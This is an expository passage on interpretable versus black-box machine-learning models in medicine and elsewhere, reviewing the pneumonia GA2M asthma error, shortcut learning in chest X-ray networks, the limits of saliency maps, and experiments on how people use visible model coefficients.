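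Caruana's team describes two repairs. One is to delete the asthma term, which leaves the average prediction roughly unchanged because every term averages zero over the training patients. The model then treats a patient with asthma like an otherwise identical patient without it, which is better but still too optimistic if asthma patients who stay at home are at much higher risk. The other repair is to redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk. Doctors have to choose how far to raise it, because no one can work out the right amount from the records.

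In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. The 1990s project had not noticed either pattern. Caruana and colleagues suspected, but had not confirmed, that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. Nobody had been looking for these patterns, so finding them is good evidence for reading a model in full.

The team compared the models' accuracy on pneumonia and on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

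| Model | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

Random forests and LogitBoost both combine many decision trees and are hard to read. The GA2M beat them on pneumonia and practically tied with LogitBoost on readmission. The pneumonia test set had 4,352 patients, of whom perhaps 470 died, so the smaller gaps between models could be due to chance.

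The table doesn't include the old neural networks. Caruana's team says they scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on this dataset, which would be roughly 0.86 and no better than the GA2M. So by 2015, a hospital with these records no longer had to give up accuracy to get a model it could understand.

### What a reader of the curves can miss

Doctors caught the asthma term because it contradicted something they knew. It is much harder for them to catch an error that matches their expectations or involves something they have no opinion about. For example, the age curve jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana's team suggests that retirement might explain the first jump by changing patients' insurance or activity, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. The second jump might also be an accident of the data, and the graph alone can't show which explanation is right.

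Correlated features are another problem. Suppose that every asthma patient in the records has an inhaler and nobody else does. One model could subtract 0.4 points for asthma, while a second ignored asthma and subtracted 0.4 points for the inhaler. Their predictions would be identical, but a doctor who read the second might think it reasonable that an inhaler protects people. Deleting the asthma term would remove the whole error from the first model, but only half of it from a third model that subtracted 0.2 points for each feature. The pneumonia records had no feature for inhalers, but they did have one for wheezing, which may carry some of the asthma effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves can change when someone adds or removes a related feature and retrains the model, and that people may be tempted to read the curves as causal when they show only correlations.

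Mistakes are also harder to find in a large model. The readmission model had over 4,000 terms, and no doctor will look at them all, so the team sorted the terms by how much each one added to a particular patient's risk and showed the top six. This is a sensible way to explain a high score, but it would hide an error like the asthma one, because a term that wrongly lowers a patient's risk would not be among the six that raise it most.

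### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Caruana and colleagues start from the common view that more accurate models are usually harder to understand. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary, at least for properly prepared tables of meaningful data.

Her own evidence comes from New York City's power grid, where her team tried to predict fires and explosions in manholes. The data were messy, combining repair tickets typed by dispatchers with cable records that went back to the nineteenth century. When the data were held constant, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by showing readable models to the power engineers, whose comments exposed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about them. After the team corrected these and retrained the models, its most accurate models were simple ones.

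This is a good argument about how people build models, and the asthma case fits it well. A comparison on a fixed dataset leaves out the corrections that builders would make if they understood their first attempt. But Rudin's evidence comes from a single project of her own, with very noisy data.

She also points to a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants for a black box that predicts loan defaults, along with an explanation of the model. Readable models did just as well as black boxes, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

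### Many equally good models

Why should simple models do so well? Rudin's answer starts from what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model, of the kinds under consideration, whose error is close to the lowest:

error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε

If the best model is wrong 30% of the time and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 31% of the time.

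In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) explains why noise makes this set large. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, so no model can predict both correctly, and many quite different models end up with similar scores. A large set is likely to contain neighbourhoods of similar functions. A complicated curve usually has a smoother one close to it that predicts almost as well, so the set probably contains some simple models too. Finding them can be hard, but software can now list every good small decision tree for some datasets.

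The argument depends on noise and on simple models being able to approximate complicated ones. Rudin accepts that photographs and language are different. If a photograph shows a chair, it always shows a chair, and very complicated neural networks dominate such tasks. Rudin and Carlson add that a single pixel means little on its own, so a network has to build useful features out of many pixels. Rudin argues that networks can still be partly readable. Her group built one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs, such as the head of a known sparrow, and adding up the similarities. She reports that it was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on.

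Breiman, by contrast, concluded from the same effect that accurate models generally had to be complicated. Bruce Hoadley of Fair Isaac (now FICO) told him that one of the company's readable scorecards had slightly beaten a neural network with 2,000 weights, and Breiman replied that this was an exception. Rudin thinks it is the rule, and that Breiman saw a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity because his simple models were too simple. He used straight-line models, and decision trees built by a 1984 algorithm that did not search for the best tree.

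The two sides partly disagree about what to call simple. On the pneumonia data, logistic regression scored 0.014 below the GA2M, while the plain GAM scored only 0.003 below it. But Rudin describes simple models as small enough to fit on an index card or a piece of paper, and the GA2M has 56 graphs, too many for an index card.

The Rashomon set also makes the inhaler problem more general. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that equally accurate additive models can use different features and have differently shaped curves. An expert can then choose the model that makes the most sense, which Rudin sees as an advantage, but could also choose the model that includes the inhaler.

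### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent rankings are less favourable to Rudin. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a public ranking of methods for tabular data, which now covers 51 datasets. In its first results, carefully tuned neural networks shared the top places with boosted trees, which are large sums of small decision trees. Since then, networks trained in advance on many other tables have moved ahead. One such network's developers report in *TabPFN-3* (2026) that its strongest version beat every method from outside its family by more than 200 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three comparisons in four. Its successor, described in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), ranked first overall and in all four subsets that its developers reported. *TabAbax* (2026) lists a rival network, Kumo-Tabular, that won about 95% of its comparisons.

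An Elo rating depends on how often a method wins, not on the margin, so these networks could be winning by amounts too small to matter to a doctor. Direct comparisons with readable models measure the margin better. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested six methods on 40 datasets. A modern version of the GA2M had the highest average AUC, at 0.9188, against 0.9174 and 0.9168 for two popular kinds of boosted trees. Its lead came from the 16 artificial datasets, and the three were nearly equal on the other 24.

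*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) did find a gap, with plain additive models performing worse than boosted trees on real datasets. A new readable model, which can give a feature different curves for different groups of cases, typically closed only about a third of that gap.

These results support a weaker claim than Rudin's. Readable models are often close to boosted trees, but boosted trees are no longer the best black boxes. In 2025 she wrote that complicated neural networks hadn't made progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". That claim now looks too strong, although the rankings don't separate noisy datasets from the rest.

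The rankings also have the weakness that the asthma case exposed. They are based on how models score on held-back records from the same source as the training data, so learning the asthma rule would not lower a network's score and would probably raise its rank a little.

### London's case for testing over explanation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues that doctors should care more about whether a model works than about how it works. Doctors often use treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for years because it seemed obvious that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

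Using a simpler model harms patients if it is less accurate and misses more disease. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless some concrete benefit makes up for the lost accuracy.

London also disputes the usual lesson of the asthma case. The model was right about who dies under standard care, and a hospital could use such a model to find patients who need more than that. It was wrong only if used to predict who would die without treatment. Every patient's outcome reflected the care they received, so he thinks the records couldn't properly show any patient's risk without treatment. He thinks the researchers needed to check what the data could support and then limit the model to uses they had tested. He worries that readable curves make people more likely to mistake a correlation for a cause.

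This is a strong criticism, and it also applies to the edited GA2M. Fixing the terms for asthma, lung disease and chest pain doesn't turn the other 53 into estimates of what would happen to patients at home. But the researchers would have learned from London's check only that the records were unsuitable in general. They could identify which patients were in danger because they could read the rule.

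Rudin answers the point about lost accuracy by arguing that there is usually little or none to lose on data like these. The GA2M's results on the pneumonia records support her, but her argument is weaker for medical images, where neural networks have a real advantage in accuracy. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

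London wants hospitals to test models in trials against standard care before relying on them. A trial of the pneumonia model could have exposed the asthma error, but only by sending asthma patients home, where some might have died. If the doctors in the trial had overruled the model and put those patients in intensive care, most would have survived, and the model's low risk scores would have looked correct again.

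## Chest X-ray models that learned the hospital instead of the disease

Caruana's team could find the asthma error because each patient's record was a list of 46 named facts whose medical significance a doctor could judge. A doctor can't do this with the individual brightness values in an X-ray, which number about 50,000 even after researchers shrink the image to 224 by 224 pixels. Researchers usually give such images to a convolutional neural network, which detects small patterns such as edges and combines them, layer by layer, into larger ones. The network in this case had nearly seven million adjustable numbers, far too many for a person to read.

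In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a neural network for detecting pneumonia works equally well at hospitals that supplied none of its training images. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources.

| Source | X-rays | Patients | Labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1.2% |
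| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 12,904 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University's network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 1.0% |

Researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested all three on new images. The scores are AUCs.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
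| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai networks each did worse on the other hospital's images than on their own. The score of the network trained on both sources fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana. The other two networks also scored a little lower in Indiana than at their own hospitals, but the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so those differences could be due to chance.

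The network scored 0.931 on the pooled images but only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images, because AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In nearly three-quarters of the pooled pairs, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other comes from NIH. A network that can recognize the hospital gets all of those pairs right without using any information from the lungs. Zech's team also tested a trivial model that ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, and it scored 0.861.

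The team also trained a separate network to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. This showed that the images contain that information, but not that pneumonia networks use it. To test whether they do, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the split between the hospitals varied. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals' images and 0.641 on Indiana's.

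Of the five networks, the one that scored highest at the two hospitals that supplied the training data did worst in Indiana. This is the best evidence in the study, and getting it did not require looking inside a network.

### How the word "portable" came to light

The test scores showed that something was wrong but not which parts of the images were responsible. To find out, Zech's team made heatmaps, which color each part of an X-ray by how much it contributed to the network's answer. The heatmaps for the network that named the hospital highlighted a metal token that technicians place near the patient to mark left or right. These tokens look different at different hospitals. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data but has no real connection to it.

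Zech published more heatmaps in a blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, for a network that diagnosed disease in NIH images. In several, the word "PORTABLE", printed in a corner of the X-ray, raised the predicted risk. Technicians take a portable machine to the bedside when a patient is too sick to go to the X-ray department, so the word is a good clue that the patient is seriously ill.

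In one example, the network gave a patient a 5% risk of pneumonia, higher than for about 97% of the images in the dataset. The high ranking was correct, because the X-ray showed possible signs of pneumonia in the lower right lung. But the network had missed this evidence. The heatmap had negative values on two of the most worrying parts of that lung, and its highest values were along the bottom edge of the picture.

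The well-known story about the word "portable" is based on a handful of heatmaps. The NIH data don't record which X-rays are portable, so Zech could not measure how much the word mattered, and the journal article mentions a portable-scanner shortcut for pneumonia only as a possibility. If networks do use this shortcut, testing at other hospitals may not reveal it, because doctors everywhere order portable X-rays for their sickest patients. The predictions would still be accurate at those hospitals, but they would be of little use to doctors, who already know which patients can't get out of bed.

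A network could tell portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with no mistakes in 6,254 images. Zech and colleagues later found that the two places used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images had inverted colors and distinctive text. These differences were obvious, but the researchers say they noticed them only after reviewing images by hand.

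### How a saliency map is made

Heatmaps of this kind are called saliency maps, and they are the usual post-hoc explanation for a model that reads images. The easiest kind to understand works by covering parts of the image:

1. Give the network the X-ray and note its score, say 0.80 for pneumonia.
2. Cover a small square of the X-ray and run the network again.
3. Record the change. If covering the word "PORTABLE" lowers the score to 0.55, that square gets a value of 0.25.
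4. Move the cover along and repeat until every part of the image has a value.
5. Color the squares by value and lay them over the X-ray.

This takes a separate run of the network for every square. *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, a study of lung cancer scans, used the method on only 20 images and lists the amount of computing as one of the method's main drawbacks. Gradient methods are faster because they use calculus to estimate, for all the pixels at once, how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker.

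Zech's maps used another shortcut. The last layers of his network divide the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 squares. For each square he calculated the probability of disease from that square's features alone, and then compared it with the average for the dataset:

value = ln(probability from the square ÷ average probability)

If the average is 1.2% and a square on its own gives 2.4%, the value is ln 2, or about +0.69. A square that gives 0.6% has a value of about −0.69.

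All of these maps show which parts of the image affected the network's answer, but not how the network used them. Rudin illustrates this with two saliency maps of a photograph of a Siberian husky, one showing the evidence for a husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. The two look almost the same, because saliency maps tend to highlight edges whichever label they are meant to explain. She adds that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label. A reader who sees only the husky map will probably think the network recognized the dog's face, even if it always got the answer wrong.

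A heat map that highlights the lungs in an X-ray doesn't show whether the network found the cloudy area that a radiologist would look for or picked up the overall brightness of one manufacturer's images. Heat maps are also little help when the clue is spread across much of the image. In Zech's sample of 100 NIH X-rays, on average, 36 of an image's 49 squares were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

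### Does an explanation have to match the model?

Rudin objects more generally, as with COMPAS, that an explanation that can't replace the model must be wrong in some cases, perhaps a tenth of them. Because the reader doesn't know which cases those are, she concludes that the reader can't trust any of the explanations or the model.

This argument works well against explanations that are themselves models, such as a short list of rules that imitates a neural network, because we can count how often their predictions match the network's. A saliency map makes no predictions to compare. An explanation that can't replace the model may also be incomplete without being wrong. For example, the statement "covering this word lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.55" can be exactly true of a network. Rudin treats incompleteness as a separate complaint, and it is the one that applies to saliency maps.

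An incomplete explanation can still expose an error. The map doesn't show how the network used the word "PORTABLE", but no use of that word would count as examining the lungs.

How much a wrong explanation matters also depends on who is using it. If explanations are right 90% of the time, a doctor with one patient and one explanation has no protection when that explanation is wrong. A developer can test an explanation that points to a word printed on the X-rays by covering the word on 500 of them and seeing whether the scores change. If they don't, the test has taken only an afternoon. Explanations with that accuracy would be very useful for finding errors. They would be much less useful for showing that a network has none, since a map with nothing odd in it is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

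This defence assumes that the explanations really are mostly right and that odd things in them will catch someone's eye.

### Planted errors

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested both assumptions by training networks with deliberately planted faults. One set of networks sorted X-rays of children's hands into five stages of bone development. Before training, they put a hospital tag reading "MGH" on the images from the pre-puberty group. In other versions, they added stripes or blurred the background. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

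They then checked that each network had learned the fault. They added the tag to images that the network had placed in other groups and measured how many it now classified as pre-puberty. They counted a network as faulty if it reclassified more than 85% of these images. For comparison, they also trained normal networks, which reclassified under 10%.

The researchers tried four kinds of gradient-based saliency map. They scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the planted signal, with 1 meaning identical. For tagged hand X-rays, the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so the maps picked out the tag. For the blurred background, they scored between 0.13 and 0.21, which is close to useless.

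The maps also raised false alarms. When the researchers gave tagged images to the normal networks, which ignored the tag, the maps still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the ideal map for a faulty network. A reviewer could reject a sound model because of such a map. These mistakes are systematic, so looking at more maps won't correct them. Adding or covering the tag and checking whether the prediction changes would, and this is how the researchers knew which networks were faulty.

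They tested two other kinds of explanation. With concept activation, the user collects images that share a feature, such as a hospital tag, and the method measures how sensitive the network's answer is to that feature. It detected the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms than the maps, but it missed the blur. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a particular answer. If the user starts with a tagged image and the network relies on the tag, the list fills with other tagged images.

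All three work much better for someone who already suspects the tag. That person knows to pull out tagged images, ask about the pre-puberty group, and collect examples of tags for the concept test. Without that suspicion, a reviewer can find the signal only by luck. If 1% of a hospital's images have a tag, a reviewer who looks at maps for 20 random images has an 82% chance of seeing no tag.

Adebayo and colleagues tried to measure this by comparing maps from faulty and normal networks on untagged images. For three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's scale, so the maps did differ. They still conclude that the methods can't reliably reveal an unknown signal. That is reasonable, but mainly because a reviewer in a hospital has only one network and no normal map for comparison.

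A study with 200 people gives more direct evidence. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. They looked at networks that identify dog breeds, some faulty and some normal, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each for use. The researchers warned half the groups about possible spurious signals. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warned | Normal, no warning | Normal, warned |
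|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People rejected a faulty network only when they had both a warning and the concept scores. Saliency maps helped a little, since people who saw them rated the faulty networks one point below the normal ones. But that rating was a 3, the middle of the scale, and a team whose reviewers answer "maybe" will probably go ahead. It is hard to know how far the result applies to hospitals, because radiologists know what belongs in an X-ray better than most people know what distinguishes a terrier.

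These results don't fit well with Rudin's comment on Zech's study. She argued that the problem would never have gone unnoticed if the team had used an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model". Her confidence in explanations is surprising, since she thinks people should stop using them. The team did notice the problem, and a post-hoc map of the kind she criticizes highlighted the word "PORTABLE". But that word is about the easiest clue there could be, since it is visible, in plain English and well away from the lungs. A difference in how two hospitals compress their images is much more like the blur, and there is little reason to expect a map to reveal it.

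### The shortcuts in COVID-19 models

Post-hoc explanation had its best success in this field in 2020, when many teams were announcing networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a network from the same sort of data. The 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection of images taken from scientific papers and websites, while the negative ones came from the NIH. Any difference between the two sources, however trivial, therefore predicted the disease perfectly.

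The network did very well on new images from these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but frequently highlighted left-right markers. They also highlighted the edges of the picture and arrows drawn on images for publication.

The researchers then trained a generative adversarial network to redraw negative X-rays so that they looked positive, and positive ones so that they looked negative. The network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed markers and changed the borders.

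Finally, they tested these leads on the COVID-19 network. When they swapped the markers between positive and negative X-rays, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose if the new marker came from a positive X-ray and fell if it came from a negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, apparently because patients were positioned differently in the two sources.

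DeGrave's team concludes that hospitals should not use such models without this kind of examination, and that testing at an outside hospital is not enough. Networks can also recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at outside hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a network that has learned to recognize men will pass the outside test.

That is a good reason to think explanations are useful even with outside testing, but it is weaker evidence that they can find an error nobody suspects. The researchers chose this task because the data looked very likely to produce shortcuts. They also knew that an earlier study had found networks using text on X-rays, and they had a large drop in performance to explain. They confirmed what the maps suggested by changing the images.

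The choice of map can matter too. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) applied two methods to a network's correct predictions on images from Leeds. Both highlighted medically sensible areas, such as the lower lungs. The more detailed one also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and writing on the X-ray, which someone using only the coarser method could easily have missed.

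### Clinicians shown a biased model

DeGrave's team had thousands of images and could rerun the network as often as they liked, but a clinician usually has one patient and a few minutes. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether image explanations would protect clinicians from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

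The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The Hospitalist reports that 226 saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. Everyone read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Two of the nine came without AI advice, to measure how accurate the clinicians were on their own (HealthDay, 2023). Six came with a prediction.

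Accuracy rose by 4.4% over that baseline when clinicians saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3% when they saw biased predictions, and the explanations did not prevent the harm, according to the summary in Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). On those figures, clinicians would be less accurate with a model that is biased in more than about 28% of cases than with no model.

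The 4.4% gain comes from comparing the ordinary model plus its explanations with no AI, so most of it may be due to the predictions rather than the explanations. The trial also used written cases, so participants couldn't examine the patient, which is how a doctor might normally catch a bad suggestion. And because each participant saw only six predictions, they had little chance to notice a recurring fault, the kind of problem saliency maps have been best at revealing. Jabbour concluded in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that explanation tools need a lot more work before clinicians can use them to understand why a model made a decision.

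Evidence from other clinical studies is mostly poor. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, found a low risk of bias in only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%). In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from the prediction was statistically significant, but the further gain from the map was not.

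The surgeons always worked through the conditions in that order, so practice could explain some of the later gains. If so, the map may have added even less than the extra 0.8 points. Another of the eight studies tested counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Participants understood and trusted these images more than two kinds of heatmap. But the 118 participants were not medical experts, and trusting an explanation more doesn't necessarily make people better at noticing when the model is wrong.

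## An experiment in which seeing the model made people miss its errors

The clinicians in Jabbour's trial saw explanations produced after the model had answered, so Rudin could blame the explanations for failing to protect them. Her remedy is to let people see the model itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Their model was only a short sum. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the sum were worse at correcting a large mistake in its answer than people who couldn't.

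The team preregistered the experiments, recording its hypotheses and planned tests before collecting any data. This makes it harder to dismiss the result as a product of trying many comparisons.

### The design

Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model's predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the square footage and the distance to the subway.

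The researchers divided people into five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two features, bathrooms and square footage, or all eight. For each model, half the people saw the coefficients, the numbers the model multiplies each feature by, and half saw only the predicted price. The fifth group had no model.

The two models' predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, matched for every apartment but one. If people who could see a model's coefficients behaved differently from people who couldn't, seeing the coefficients had to be the reason.

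In the first experiment, participants practiced on ten apartments and learned what each had really sold for. They then went through twelve more without feedback, in three steps for each:

1. Guess what the model will predict.
2. See the model's prediction and rate how likely it is to be right.
3. Estimate the actual price.

The first ten of these apartments were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overpriced both.

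### One bedroom and three bathrooms

The two-feature model is:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Apartment 12, which the researchers made up, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model priced it like this:

| Part of the sum | Amount |
|---|---|
| 3 bathrooms × $350,000 | $1,050,000 |
| 726 square feet × $1,000 | $726,000 |
| Adjustment | −$260,000 |
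| Predicted price | $1,516,000 |

Participants saw this as $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the same apartment would come to $816,000, which is realistic. A practice apartment with one bedroom, one bathroom and 750 square feet sold for $849,000.

So the model adds $700,000 for two more bathrooms in a home with one bedroom, even though the floor area stays the same and the bathrooms would take space from other rooms. Its weight on bathrooms is probably so high because, in ordinary apartments, extra bathrooms tend to come with extra bedrooms and other things that buyers pay for. The eight-feature model gives bathrooms the same weight. It also includes the number of bedrooms, but it can't account for how the two numbers relate, and it also predicted about $1.5 million.

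People who could see the model's coefficients had enough information to find the mistake, because the model added $350,000 per bathroom and the one-bedroom apartment had three bathrooms. People who couldn't see the coefficients had to notice that the price looked wrong for the apartment.

Because apartment 12 doesn't exist, it has no true price. The researchers measured how far each person's estimate was from the model's prediction and treated a larger distance as better correction. This is reasonable when the prediction is clearly too high, but it doesn't separately measure whether people noticed the error. A person who noticed the problem and cautiously took off $50,000 looks the same as one who noticed nothing and guessed a bit low.

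Apartment 11 was real, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-feature model predicted $1,190,000, and it had sold for $649,000.

### People corrected less when they saw the coefficients

For the first experiment, the team recruited 1,250 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and put about 250 in each group.

Seeing the two-feature model's coefficients did help people guess its predictions, and they did so better than any other group (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001). Here t is the difference between groups divided by its standard error, p is the chance of a difference at least that large if the groups did not really differ, and 994 reflects the sample size.

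This understanding didn't help people use the model better. On the ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5). On average, both groups would have done better by copying the model.

Showing people the model's coefficients was supposed to help them, but on apartment 12, those who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those who didn't (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003, where F is a related statistic for comparing groups). The published variance figures imply a gap of roughly $37,000, which is small for an apartment that the model overpriced by several hundred thousand dollars.

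For apartment 11, the four groups with a model did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's prediction (F(3, 994) = 1.03, p = 0.379). But the estimates of people who saw the coefficients were further from the real sale price (F(1, 994) = 31.98, p < 0.001).

Both can be true because the distance between an estimate and the model's prediction doesn't show whether the estimate is above or below it. Estimates of $1.1 million and $1.3 million are equally far from a prediction of $1.2 million, but the first is $451,000 above the real price and the second is $651,000 above it. People without a model did better on this apartment than people with one, although the model had helped on the ordinary apartments.

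Most participants probably knew little about Manhattan prices, so in the second experiment the researchers divided all the prices by ten and recruited 750 new people. This time they predicted in advance that seeing the coefficients would make people correct the model's errors less.

They were right about apartment 12 (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001). The implied gap was about $7,000 on a prediction of about $150,000, proportionally almost twice the gap in the first experiment. On apartment 11, the distance from the model again did not differ significantly (t(594) = −1.82, p = 0.069), and people who saw the coefficients again made worse final estimates (t(594) = 2.63, p = 0.008).

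### Making one's own estimate first

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before learning that there was a model. They then went through the apartments again, this time seeing the model's predictions and their own first estimates. One group saw the predictions labeled "Human Expert", which made no significant difference.

Asking for two estimates let the researchers calculate the weight of advice:

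weight = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Suppose someone first values apartment 12 at $800,000, then sees the model's price of $1.5 million and settles on $1,150,000. They moved $350,000 of the $700,000 between their first estimate and the model's, so the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if they had ignored the model and 1 if they had adopted its price.

The average weight did not differ significantly between people who saw the two-feature model's coefficients and people with the hidden eight-feature model (t(819) = 1.27, p = 0.205). More importantly, seeing the coefficients no longer made people significantly worse at correcting the model on either apartment 11 (t(798) = −0.96, p = 0.337) or apartment 12 (t(798) = −0.19, p = 0.847).

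Making an estimate first may protect people from a model's mistakes, since anyone who has already valued the apartment has had to look at its layout. But everyone in this experiment estimated first, so the only comparison is with the earlier experiments, which also had more practice apartments and asked people to guess the model's predictions.

A pilot study showed that the protection could be fragile. Participants saw how the model worked, then estimated each apartment's price just before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-feature model's coefficients made first estimates closer to the predictions, which they hadn't seen yet (t(239) = −3.42, p < 0.001). The researchers suspect that these people had started using the model's prices per bathroom and per square foot themselves.

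If so, an estimate is independent only when someone makes it before learning the model's rule. Researchers can easily arrange that in an experiment, but a judge who has worked with a published risk formula for a year already knows it before each hearing.

### Pointing out the odd layout

The fourth experiment tested whether people who saw the coefficients had overlooked the strange layout. The team recruited 800 new people, used only the two-feature model, and no longer asked anyone to guess its predictions. The two odd apartments were apartment 12 and one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model priced at $1,140,000.

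Half the participants saw a red message with each odd apartment, warning them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take this into account. The table compares people who saw the coefficients with people who didn't. A negative t means those who saw the coefficients corrected the model less.

| | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| No message | t(393) = −3.65, p < 0.001 | t(395) = −3.51, p < 0.001 |
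| Message | t(401) = −0.004, p = 0.996 | t(394) = −1.64, p = 0.101 |

Without the message, seeing the coefficients was again harmful, but with it, the groups did not differ significantly. The message also improved people's estimates overall, for both the larger apartment (t(791) = −4.72, p < 0.001) and the smaller one (t(795) = −5.00, p < 0.001).

### Overload and anchoring

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two causes. One is information overload, where people who have a lot of numbers to take in may fail to notice what is odd about a case. The other is anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen.

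The anchor they mean is the participant's own guess at the model's prediction, which stayed on the screen in the first two experiments. People who knew the coefficients guessed accurately, so for apartment 12 they saw a very high number. People who couldn't see the coefficients often assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. They guessed too low, and this mistake may have pulled their final estimates in the right direction.

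The fourth experiment removed the guess and the harm remained, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation. The model's prediction could still act as an anchor, but every participant who had a model saw it.

The evidence for overload is weaker than it first looks, because a difference can stop being significant without changing much. With the message, the groups no longer differed significantly, as expected if people had overlooked the layout. If the four comparisons in the table are about equally precise, the message reduced the gap by about 2.6 standard errors for the larger apartment, which is good evidence of a real change, but by only about 1.3 for the smaller one, which could easily be chance.

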